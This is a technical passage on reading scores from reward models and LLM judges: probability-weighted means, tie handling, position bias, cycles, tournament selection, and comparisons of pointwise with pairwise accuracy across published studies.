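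Both guarantees require each answer to keep the same score across comparisons. A generative model that samples a new score for every comparison can prefer A one time and B the next. Even over many comparisons, it can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X more often than not. For example, this happens if, on a scale from 1 to 9, X gets 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, Y gets 1, 6 or 8, and Z gets 3, 5 or 7. X then outscores Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y outscores Z in five, and Z outscores X in five. Using each answer's mean score removes the circle, since all three means are 5 and the answers tie.

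### Reading a score from digit probabilities

At the point where a generative model writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible token. Suppose these are the probabilities for the two sky answers:

| Digit | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 |

The user can take the most likely digit (the mode), sample one digit, average several sampled digits, or calculate the mean from the probabilities. For answer A, the mean is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.1.

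| Readout | Answer A | Answer B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely digit | 4 | 3 | A |
| One sampled digit | 4, 3 or 2 | 4 or 3 | B 44.5%, A 27.5%, tie 28.0% |
| Average of four sampled digits | around 3.1 | around 3.45 | B 65.5%, A 19.3%, tie 15.2% |
| Mean over digit probabilities | 3.1 | 3.45 | B |

A ranks higher by the most likely digit, but B ranks higher by the mean, which also counts the 40% chance of a 2. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the related general point that two distributions can have the same mode but different means.

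The most likely digit is the best guess if every wrong digit is equally bad, while the mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error. But the mean treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which the annotators may not have intended. It also hides the shape of the distribution, since an even split between 2 and 4 has the same mean as putting all the probability on 3. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the mean as the score but separately measures how far the whole distribution lies from the human label, in tests on HelpSteer2 and other datasets.

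The model also assigns some probability to tokens that are not scores, such as spaces and punctuation. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) therefore calculates probabilities over the valid score tokens only. If 3 has a probability of 0.36, 4 has 0.54 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, dividing by 0.90 gives 0.4 and 0.6, and the mean is 3.6. Without that division, the answer would score 3.24 only because some of the probability went to other tokens.

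The same choice arises when a model answers yes or no instead of writing a digit. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that spell "yes" and divides by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An output that scores 0.9 then ranks above one that scores 0.6, whereas taking the more likely word gives both a "yes". Sampling a single verdict also produces many ties and discards most of the information needed for ranking.

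A Bradley-Terry probability can also use the whole distribution. *IRPM* (2026), which trains a pointwise generative model on preferences, replaces the fixed score in the Bradley-Terry formula with sampled scores. In the example, averaging the formula over every combination of digits gives B a 0.566 probability of winning, compared with 0.587 from applying it once to the two means.

Averaging samples works even when a model's provider returns only text, without probabilities. It can also give a different result from the mean over digit probabilities when the model reasons first. Suppose the model finds an error in half of its possible analyses of an answer and then gives a 2 with certainty, but misses the error in the other half and gives a 4 with certainty. After any one analysis, the mean over digit probabilities is exactly 2 or exactly 4. Averaging scores from many analyses gives about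 3, because it accounts for the uncertainty about which analysis the model will write.

For Hu and colleagues' model, averaging two evaluations raised the average score on five benchmarks from 77.4 to 79.2, and averaging four raised it to 80.2. HelpSteer3-Preference also reported gains from averaging 32 evaluations. Each extra sample requires another full evaluation, while the mean over digit probabilities requires only one.

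### How much the mean improves accuracy

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean with the most likely digit on four judges, none of which the researchers trained further. Three of them, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, are general-purpose models prompted for a score from 1 to 9, not reward models trained on both preferences and ratings. The fourth, Prometheus-2-7B, is a partial exception because its developers tuned it to both score and compare answers.

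The tests used the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human comparisons, on which all the human judges agreed. A correct preference earned one point and a tie half a point. The judges either gave a score immediately or wrote a short explanation first. These are the RewardBench results for pointwise queries:

| Judge | Explanation first, mode | Explanation first, mean | No explanation, mode | No explanation, mean |
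|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

The mean scores higher in all eight comparisons. The study's overall count, 92 wins in 120 cases, also includes queries that show two answers together and counts each category of RewardBench separately. The mean scores higher in 33 of the 40 pointwise cases (19 of the 20 without an explanation and 14 of the 20 with one). Many of these cases share a judge or a set of answers, so they are not independent tests, but the direction is consistent.

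Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the mean and 1.4 points for the mode. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening: once a judge has written an argument for one verdict, nearly all the probability falls on the matching digit, so the mean adds little information beyond the mode. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's digit distribution averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

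This doesn't show that reasoning harms pointwise scoring in general. The researchers tried only one prompt for eliciting explanations in each setting, and each judge wrote only one explanation per answer. Averaging over many sampled explanations could recover some of the lost spread. The researchers also didn't test models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before scoring, as Hu and colleagues' model was.

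*Z-Reward* (2026) trains a smaller image reward model, the student, to imitate a large teacher model. The teacher reasons about an image and then produces a distribution over scores. The student learns to reproduce that distribution without writing any reasoning, so each query takes much less compute.

A wide spread in a judge's score distribution is also a weak sign that human annotators would disagree. On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues compared the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution with the spread of the human ratings. The correlation was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity.

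A risk-averse readout lowers the score by subtracting a measure of how far the distribution extends below its mean. In the sky example, this reduces A from 3.1 to about 2.40 and B from 3.45 to about 3.12, which widens B's lead. When the models gave no explanations, Wang and colleagues found only small gains over the plain mean on RewardBench, from 88.0 to 88.4 for GPT-4o and from 79.3 to 79.9 for Llama.

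### Ties and how benchmarks count them

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, Llama's most likely digit was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs, and GPT-4o's in 17%. On those tied pairs, the mean was higher for the better answer 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties should raise Llama's accuracy by 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 percentage points, close to the actual gap of 7.1. On pairs without a tie, the mean and the most likely digit were about equally accurate.

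The credit given for ties therefore greatly affects the reported accuracy. With half a point per tie, Llama's most likely digit scores 72.2. If ties received no credit, as under RM-Bench's strict inequality, the same outputs would score about 55. Excluding tied pairs would give about 84. The last two figures are approximate because RewardBench averages over categories of different sizes. Scalar-head models rarely produce exact ties, so the choice of rule mainly affects generative models.

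Ties become a bigger problem when a benchmark has more answers per prompt. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests whether a model can identify the best of four long answers. An item counts as wrong if any of the three worse answers ties with the best one. Generative models consistently did worse when scoring each answer than when choosing among all four, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to tied scores. A probability-weighted mean over the score digits would break many of those ties, so part of the deficit may come from the tie rule and from how the score is read from the model.

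A finer scale doesn't reliably help when the score is taken from the mode, the model's most likely score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's tie rate with the mode rose from 17% to 20%, and its RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.0 to 81.7. Language models tend to give round numbers more probability. In one test on the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them. The finer scale did help when the researchers rounded the mean to the nearest whole score, reducing GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3% and raising its accuracy from 85.2 to 86.5.

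Hu and colleagues chose half-point steps for a similar reason. They wanted more levels than whole numbers provide, but in preliminary tests with steps of 0.1, the evidence in the written analysis often didn't support the scores.

Failed outputs can create ties too. In *RMGAP* (2026), a program searches the model's text for a whole number from 1 to 10 and assigns a 5 after three failed attempts. Two answers that the model fails to score then tie at 5, and a good answer that it fails to score loses to a mediocre one that gets a 6. Wang and colleagues instead assign the lowest score, 1, when they find no valid score. These rules matter little for a model that nearly always follows the format, but three fine-tuned judges tested by Huang and colleagues gave invalid responses in 46.7%, 71.2% and 73.9% of cases when asked to score single answers. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on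 pairwise selection.

### Choosing among attribute scores

A scalar-head model can avoid digits altogether and still need a readout. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a linear layer that turns the final hidden state into five numbers, one for each attribute that the annotators rated. To rank answers, a user has to pick one of these numbers or combine them. For some of their training runs, the researchers used a "goodness" score:

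goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Suppose the model predicts these ratings for two answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| E | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

D scores higher than E on helpfulness, 3.0 to 2.8. D also has the higher plain mean of all five, 2.84 to 2.40, largely because it is longer. E has the higher goodness score, 5.84 to 5.49, because that score gives correctness the most weight and leaves out verbosity. The network's predictions are the same in all three cases.

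In HelpSteer2's human ratings, correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so shifting weight between those two will usually make little difference. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so including it with equal weight, as the plain mean does, adds a quantity almost unrelated to how helpful people found the answer.

SMORM, the model with a preference head and a rating head, can perform very differently depending on which head is used. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma version on 400,000 preference pairs and the GPT-written ratings of UltraFeedback. It scored 72.8 on RewardBench with the preference head and 63.6 with the mean of the attribute ratings. On the difficult chat questions, however, the attribute mean scored higher, 48.3 against 45.5.

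Developers can choose weights by testing them on labelled pairs, but those pairs are then no longer an independent test. HelpSteer2 uses the goodness weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected answers on RewardBench prompts. A RewardBench score calculated with the same weights would therefore tend to overstate how well the model ranks new answers.

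## Comparing two outputs in one query

In pairwise mode, a reward model reads two outputs for the same prompt together and predicts which is better. It can compare the outputs directly, which a model that scores single outputs can't do. But the prediction may change when the user swaps the order of the two outputs, and predictions for several pairs may not fit any single ranking. Most measurements of these effects come from general-purpose language models prompted to compare outputs, or from judges trained only on preference pairs, not from models trained on both preferences and ratings.

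### From two outputs to a verdict

To compare the sky answers, a scalar comparator takes the prompt, answer B and answer A as one text. In the earlier example it returned 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.599 that B is better. Most language models process text from left to right, so the network can use the first answer while processing the second, but not the reverse. The order of the answers can therefore affect the score, and putting A first may not give −0.4. If it gives 0.2 instead, a probability of 0.550 that A is better, the comparator favours whichever answer comes first.

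A generative model takes longer to compare two outputs. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) receives a prompt, two answers and instructions. The instructions include criteria such as accuracy and level of detail, and tell it not to favour an answer for its position or length. The model reasons at length, then writes "Assistant 1" or "Assistant 2" in a box, and a program extracts the choice. It can't choose a tie. It was trained by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 preference pairs, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 otherwise.

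Another version of the judge gives its choice without reasoning. With 32 billion parameters each, the reasoning judge scored 91.2 on RewardBench and the direct judge scored 90.4. The reasoning judge led by 7.4 points on the benchmark's reasoning questions but trailed by 4.0 on the difficult chat questions. Taking the majority of 16 sampled verdicts raised the reasoning judge's overall score to 91.9.

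The verdict can also be two scores. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained one judge to pick the better answer and another to read both answers and score each, with the higher score winning. The second judge still works in pairwise mode, so its score for an answer can depend on the other answer, and a user can't treat it as a pointwise score.

### What the rival adds

Suppose two solutions to 17 × 24 both begin with 17 × 20 = 340. One then computes 17 × 4 = 68 and reaches 408, while the other computes 17 × 4 = 58 and reaches 398. A judge that reads both can find the step where they differ and check only that product. If it read only the wrong solution, it would have to check every step, because nothing in the text shows which one is wrong.

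Direct comparison can also separate outputs that deserve nearly the same score, like the two sky answers. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang et al., 2026) gives the example of two edited images that both follow the instruction and score similarly but differ in realism. *From What to Why* (2025) uses head-to-head comparisons to choose among conditions for chemical reactions, on the grounds that absolute scores are hard to calibrate and noisy when candidates are nearly equal.

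However, comparison only helps with the differences between outputs, so it won't reveal a mistake that both solutions share. The other output can also change which qualities count. A short answer may seem incomplete next to a thorough one but pleasantly direct next to a rambling one. A model also doesn't necessarily use the extra information. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between scalar comparators and pointwise scalar models trained on the same preferences.

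### Position bias

Position bias is easy to detect by asking a judge to compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this for 1,120 pairs with three prompted judges. The two verdicts contradicted each other on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of answers that contain advertising, eight prompted judges were inconsistent in 31.4% of cases on average, and the lowest rate was 24.4%.

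The direction of the bias differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries on which the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and it chose the second summary both times on 794 of them and the first both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and favoured the second summary much less strongly. Judges trained for the task can also be biased. SpeechJudge, a model fine-tuned to compare recordings, was 29.4 points more accurate when the correct recording came second, according to *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026). However, that benchmark tests specific vocal attributes, and SpeechJudge was trained mainly to judge overall naturalness.

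The direction of position bias can reverse between tasks for the same judge. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked prompted judges to compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among the pairs where swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favoured the first text in 97% of the readability pairs but 3% of the essay pairs. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

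Judges are inconsistent mostly on outputs of similar quality. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of pairs in the quarter closest in quality and 96% in the quarter furthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that overall consistency is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge ranks texts. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs, but the ranking built from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78% of the pairs, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.691.

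This argument applies best to collections that range from poor to excellent. In best-of-N selection, one model generates all the outputs for one prompt, so many may be close in quality. A judge that can't separate close pairs will often fail to find the best output. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

### Remedies

*DIAL* (2026) groups existing remedies into those that correct verdicts at evaluation time and those that change the judge through training. The simplest correction is to query the judge with the outputs in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, the user accepts them; otherwise, the user records a tie.

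When the judge gives probabilities, the user can average them. Let p_ij be the probability that output i beats output j when i comes first, and p_ji the probability that j beats i when j comes first. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) gives the balanced probability as

q_ij = (p_ij + 1 − p_ji) / 2.

For the sky answers, B's balanced probability is (0.599 + 1 − 0.550) / 2 = 0.524, and A's is 0.476. The two always add up to 1, so the order no longer matters. But averaging can't produce a preference if the judge always chooses the first output, because every pair then gets exactly 0.5.

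A user can also average before applying σ. The scalar comparator's two outputs, 0.4 with B first and 0.2 with A first, split into a preference of 0.1 for B and a bonus of 0.3 for the first place:

0.4 = 0.1 + 0.3 and 0.2 = −0.1 + 0.3.

Taking half the difference between the two outputs, (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1, removes the bonus. The resulting score is antisymmetric, meaning s(a, b) = −s(b, a).

Some designs are antisymmetric without a second query. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the difference between two separate scores has this property automatically, since r(a) − r(b) = −(r(b) − r(a)). The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead turns each output into a list of numbers and combines the lists of two outputs by an antisymmetric formula. With two numbers per output, the formula is

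s(a, b) = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂,

and swapping a and b reverses its sign. Both designs process each output separately, however, so they give up the chance to compare two solutions step by step.

Training on swapped pairs, as Wang and colleagues did with their Pairwise Justifier, still lets the judge read both outputs together. Whitehouse and colleagues also put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and reward the judge only if both verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first output would get half the available reward if each verdict were scored separately, but it gets none under this rule.

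The 70-billion-parameter judge trained with a reward for consistency on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs chose the better output in both presentation orders on 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 48.6% for the language model it started from. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with DPO, reached 56.6%, which suggests that the consistency reward explains only part of the gain.

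### How averaging hides inconsistency

If a judge can't declare ties and gives different verdicts in the two orders, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. The pair therefore contributes exactly one half to accuracy averaged over both orders:

averaged accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × share with conflicting verdicts.

Three imaginary judges, each tested on 100 pairs, have the same averaged accuracy:

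| Judge | Right in both orders | Conflicting verdicts | Wrong in both orders | Averaged accuracy | Accuracy if both must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| K | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| L | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 60% |

An averaged accuracy of 80% is thus compatible with any inconsistency rate from 0 to 40%. The stricter rule, which counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, gives the three judges different scores, but it doesn't show which is most useful. Judge L is never wrong in both orders, so a user who treats conflicting verdicts as ties gets 60 correct verdicts, 40 ties and no errors from L, compared with 80 correct verdicts and 20 errors from J.

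Published results use both rules. Whitehouse and colleagues show each RewardBench pair in one random order, which has the same expected score as averaging over both orders, but they use the stricter rule for JudgeBench. Their 60.0% on JudgeBench could correspond to an averaged accuracy between 60% and 80%. For a pointwise model with fixed scores and no ties, the two rules give the same accuracy.

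### Asking the same question again

A generative judge that samples its text can change its verdict even when the input, including the order of the answers, stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied this with two prompted judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks in ten categories. For each task, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times.

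The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. On many questions the judges gave the same verdict nearly every time, while eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20% for each judge. One question reached 56%, which is possible only because the judges could declare ties. Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. If a judge chooses A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, its flip rate is 20%, but two independent runs disagree 32% of the time.

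Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so the flips reflect both sampling noise and position bias. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely next token instead of sampling, lowered the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small computational differences between runs, but if the order still varied, position bias could explain some of them. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

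The judges often chose a clear winner even though their separate scores were close. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced comparison exaggerates weak or nonexistent differences. Comparison could also be detecting small differences that the scores miss, just as human annotators consistently preferred one of two equally rated answers. Without human labels for these pairs, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The separate scores were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points when a judge scored the same answer repeatedly.

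The study is small, and both judges are older, inexpensive models from a single company. Yagubyan also chose pairs of good answers, so the flip rates would probably be lower for pairs with a clear winner. GPT-4o-mini's reported bias towards the answer shown first is also uncertain. Answer A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, but GPT-4o-mini had written the A answers, so it may have preferred its own style. When comparing summaries in *BayesJudge*, the same model mostly favoured the one shown second.

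### Cycles

Suppose a judge prefers A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C is more complete. Each verdict is reasonable, but no ranking agrees with all three. Such a cycle can arise because different pairings lead the judge to focus on different qualities. It can also arise by chance. If coin flips decided the three verdicts, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

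*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often prompted judges give cyclic verdicts on RewardBench 2. Each prompt has four answers, which make six pairs, and a prompt counts as conflicted if its verdicts contain any cycle. The rate averaged 4.9% across judges and reached 6.7% for Qwen3-32B. Flipping a coin for every pair would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts fit a ranking.

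A low cycle rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges well. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with several sets of instructions and found that the more accurate sets also produced more cycles. Two of the sets use the same criteria, but one tells the judge to look for a clear winner and the other tells it to declare a tie when in doubt. The second had a lower cycle rate (2.3% versus 5.7%) but was also less accurate (76.8% versus 82.0%). A tie can't be part of a cycle, but it counts as a mistake when accuracy is measured. The apparent conflict between accuracy and consistency may therefore largely reflect how readily the judge declares ties.

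Brocai and Becker presented each pair in both orders and treated conflicting verdicts as ties. They found no strict cycles (0.0% of sets of three texts) for any of their six judges on either task. More often, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This inconsistency occurred in 3.6% to 29.3% of sets. It can be sensible, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

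Unlike fixed scores, the antisymmetric formula above can represent a group whose majority preferences form a cycle, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains. If the pairs of numbers for A, B and C are points spaced evenly around a circle, each output beats the next by the same score, 0.866.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The most direct way to rank several outputs is to compare every pair and count wins. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the output with the most wins is acceptable as long as the judge correctly decides every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable output, even if it gets other pairs wrong. For example, with three acceptable outputs and five unacceptable ones, each acceptable output has at least five wins. An unacceptable output can beat only the other four unacceptable ones, so it can't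 come first.

Cycles can leave the top outputs tied. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, then A, B and C have two wins each. Liu and colleagues remove the smallest set of verdicts that breaks every cycle, then score each output by its wins minus its losses. If they drop the verdict that C beats A, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. Dropping either of the other two verdicts in the cycle would be equally justified but would put a different output first, so the order is partly arbitrary. Policies trained with this method did slightly better on Arena Hard than policies trained on plain win rates, scoring 52.7 against 51.4 in one setting and 52.3 against 51.8 in another. Each figure is the better of two training runs, so these small differences are uncertain.

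When each output is compared with only some of the others, its win count depends on which opponents it faced. An output with three wins against weak opponents may be worse than one with two wins against strong opponents. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each output with four random opponents and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. The formula is the same as in the training loss, but the fit assigns one number to each output and leaves the judge unchanged. Elo ratings, which *Reward Reasoning Model* borrows from chess, also account for opponents' strength. If every output is compared with every other once and there are no ties, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking as win counts.

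A knockout finds only a winner, but for eight outputs it needs 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. If the best output has a 90% chance of winning any comparison, it wins all three rounds with probability 0.9³, or 73%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses seven comparisons for eight outputs, but keeps a current winner and tests it against each remaining output in turn. Under the same assumption, the best output is the final winner 90% of the time if it comes last in the list and 48% if it comes first, and averages 65% if the list is shuffled.

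*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that early elimination of a strong candidate was rarely a problem. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a strong grader scoring each mathematical proof separately chose better proofs than a knockout tournament or a comparison of all pairs.

Repeating each comparison makes the best output more likely to win a knockout. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) studies a version in which a majority of several verdicts decides which output advances. With three independent verdicts per comparison, the best output's chance of winning each round rises from 90% to 97.2%, and its chance of winning the knockout from 73% to 92%. Position bias means the verdicts are not independent, because a judge that favours the output shown first can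 make the same mistake every time. Users therefore need to split the repeated queries between the two orders.

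## Which mode is more accurate

Pairwise mode is more accurate in most published comparisons, but much of its lead can disappear when a tie earns half a point instead of zero. For models trained on both preferences and ratings, the most direct evidence comes from *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), which tested three such models in both modes on the same pairs. The better-controlled experiments used judges trained only on preferences, and in those the two modes were nearly equal in accuracy.

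### What a fair comparison needs

A developer deciding how to query an existing model should test one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) in both modes. Deciding which mode to train a new model for requires comparing two models trained from the same base model on the same judgements, one in each mode. The two tests can give different answers, because a checkpoint trained far more on scoring than on comparing may do better at scoring for that reason alone.

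A comparison of the two modes has to run the pairwise queries with the answers in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to judge JudgeBench pairs. The model judged 67.4% of the pairs correctly in one order and 42.3% in the other. When it scored the answers separately, it ordered 46.3% of the pairs correctly and tied on 26.9%, for an accuracy of 59.8% if each tie counts as half correct. Testing only one order could therefore have put pairwise mode almost 8 percentage points ahead of separate scoring or more than 17 behind it.

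Both modes also need the same rule for ties. Suppose a pointwise model orders 70 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 20 and gets 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 70% if ties count as errors, 80% if they count as half correct and 87.5% if researchers exclude them. A pairwise judge that must always choose, and chooses correctly on 78 pairs, is more accurate only if ties count as errors. That rule therefore favours pairwise mode. Pointwise mode benefits if a pairwise judge gets credit only when it chooses correctly with the responses in both orders.

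The comparison should also give both modes equal computation. To compare two answers, a pointwise judge writes two judgements and reads one answer for each. A pairwise judge that covers both orders also writes two judgements, but reads both answers for each. Averaging many samples in one mode but taking only one in the other would create an advantage unrelated to the mode. Differences in how scores are read out can also create such an advantage, since a probability-weighted mean of the digits breaks many of the ties left by taking the most likely digit.

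### Prometheus 2 in both modes

Prometheus 2 is a generative judge that can score one answer from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two. Kim and colleagues started from 20,000 instructions, each with five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5. They paired the answers to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which gave 200,000 pairs, and marked the higher-scored answer in each pair as preferred. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for every pair. Because the preferences come from the scores, they add no new judgement, unlike those in HelpSteer2-Preference, and no pair contains two equally rated answers.

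The researchers trained one copy of the base model to score and another to compare, then merged the two sets of weights. In the simplest form of merging, every weight in the final model is an average of the two:

θ_final = α θ_scoring + (1 − α) θ_comparing.

Prometheus 2 uses a merging variant that randomly drops part of what each copy learned and scales up the rest before combining the copies. Kim and colleagues then tested the merged models and three other judges on human-labelled pairs in both modes. Each cell below gives pointwise accuracy, then pairwise accuracy.

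| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion parameters | 74.2 / 74.7 | 63.2 / 70.8 | 68.1 / 75.1 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 81.5 / 85.5 | 61.7 / 72.0 | 66.5 / 80.0 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion parameters | 46.6 / 75.6 | 48.1 / 69.1 | 47.4 / 76.6 |
| GPT-4 | 83.7 / 91.0 | 68.0 / 79.9 | 54.3 / 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.6 / 94.6 | 62.7 / 77.7 | 61.0 / 82.9 |

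Auto-J is an earlier judge that was also trained on both tasks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are general-purpose models that were only prompted. Pairwise mode is more accurate in all fifteen comparisons, by up to 29 points.

Part of this lead comes from how ties were counted. In pointwise mode, a pair counted as correct only if the answer people preferred got the higher score, so every tie was an error. Auto-J's pointwise accuracy is below 50% on all three benchmarks. Ranking each pair at random, without ties, would give about 50%, so ties probably account for many of its errors.

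For Prometheus 2, ties could account for the whole gap between rating and pairwise accuracy. If each tie earned half a point, the 7-billion-parameter model would need to tie on 15% of the MT-Bench pairs and 14% of the Auto-J Eval pairs for its ratings to match its pairwise accuracy. The larger model would need to tie on 21% and 27%. Such rates are plausible on a five-point scale, since GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B tied at similar rates on a nine-point scale. But the published accuracies don't separate ties from wrong orderings, so the true gap is unknown.

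Kim and colleagues also report one pairwise accuracy per benchmark instead of one for each order of the answers, so their results don't show position bias. These benchmarks also contain no reference answers, although the judges had learned to use one. On FLASK, a set of answers with human scores, removing the reference lowered the smaller model's correlation with those scores from 0.545 to 0.425. In pairwise mode the rival answer can partly replace a reference, so the lack of one may hurt pointwise mode more.

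How developers combine the two kinds of training also affects the modes differently. Kim and colleagues compared several recipes on the same 7-billion-parameter base, using the correlation with GPT-4's scores to measure scoring and the agreement with people to measure comparison:

| Training | Correlation of scores | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8 |
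| Preferences only | not tested | 72.6 |
| Both, mixed in one run | 0.485 | 73.1 |
| Both, separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5 |

Training on both kinds of data in one run made the model worse at scoring than training on scores alone. The same happened with the larger base model, where the correlation fell from 0.625 to 0.595. Merging avoided this loss. (The 0.624 average includes a FLASK correlation of 0.659, but the main results give 0.617 for that model, which would lower the average to 0.610.) Comparing modes on the mixed checkpoint would therefore have understated how accurate pointwise mode can be.

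Averaging any two models can reduce noise, so Kim and colleagues also merged pairs of models trained on the same task from different random starts. The merged scoring models reached a correlation of 0.517, and the merged comparison models reached an accuracy of 72.2. Both results were slightly below those of the single models, so the benefit of merging seems to come from combining the tasks.

### LLaVA-Critic and UnifiedReward

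In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to judge answers to questions about images, using about 73,000 scoring examples and 40,000 comparisons. The scores came from GPT-4o. About 15,000 of the comparisons came from human judgements or corrections, and the rest came from ratings by GPT-4V. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark for which people both rated single answers and compared pairs.

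| Training examples | Correlation with human ratings | Pair accuracy, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 55.0 |
| Scoring only | 0.311 | 66.4 |
| Comparison only | 0.249 | 65.9 |
| Both | 0.314 | 68.9 |

These figures can't show which mode is more accurate because they measure different things. Suppose people rate two answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 2 and 1. A model that scores the first pair 2 and 1 and the second pair 4 and 3 orders both pairs correctly, but its scores have a correlation of −0.6 with the human ratings because it scores the second pair higher than the first. A correlation of 0.314 is therefore compatible with a wide range of pair accuracies. To compare the modes, Xiong and colleagues would have to turn the scores into preferences on the pairs that people compared.

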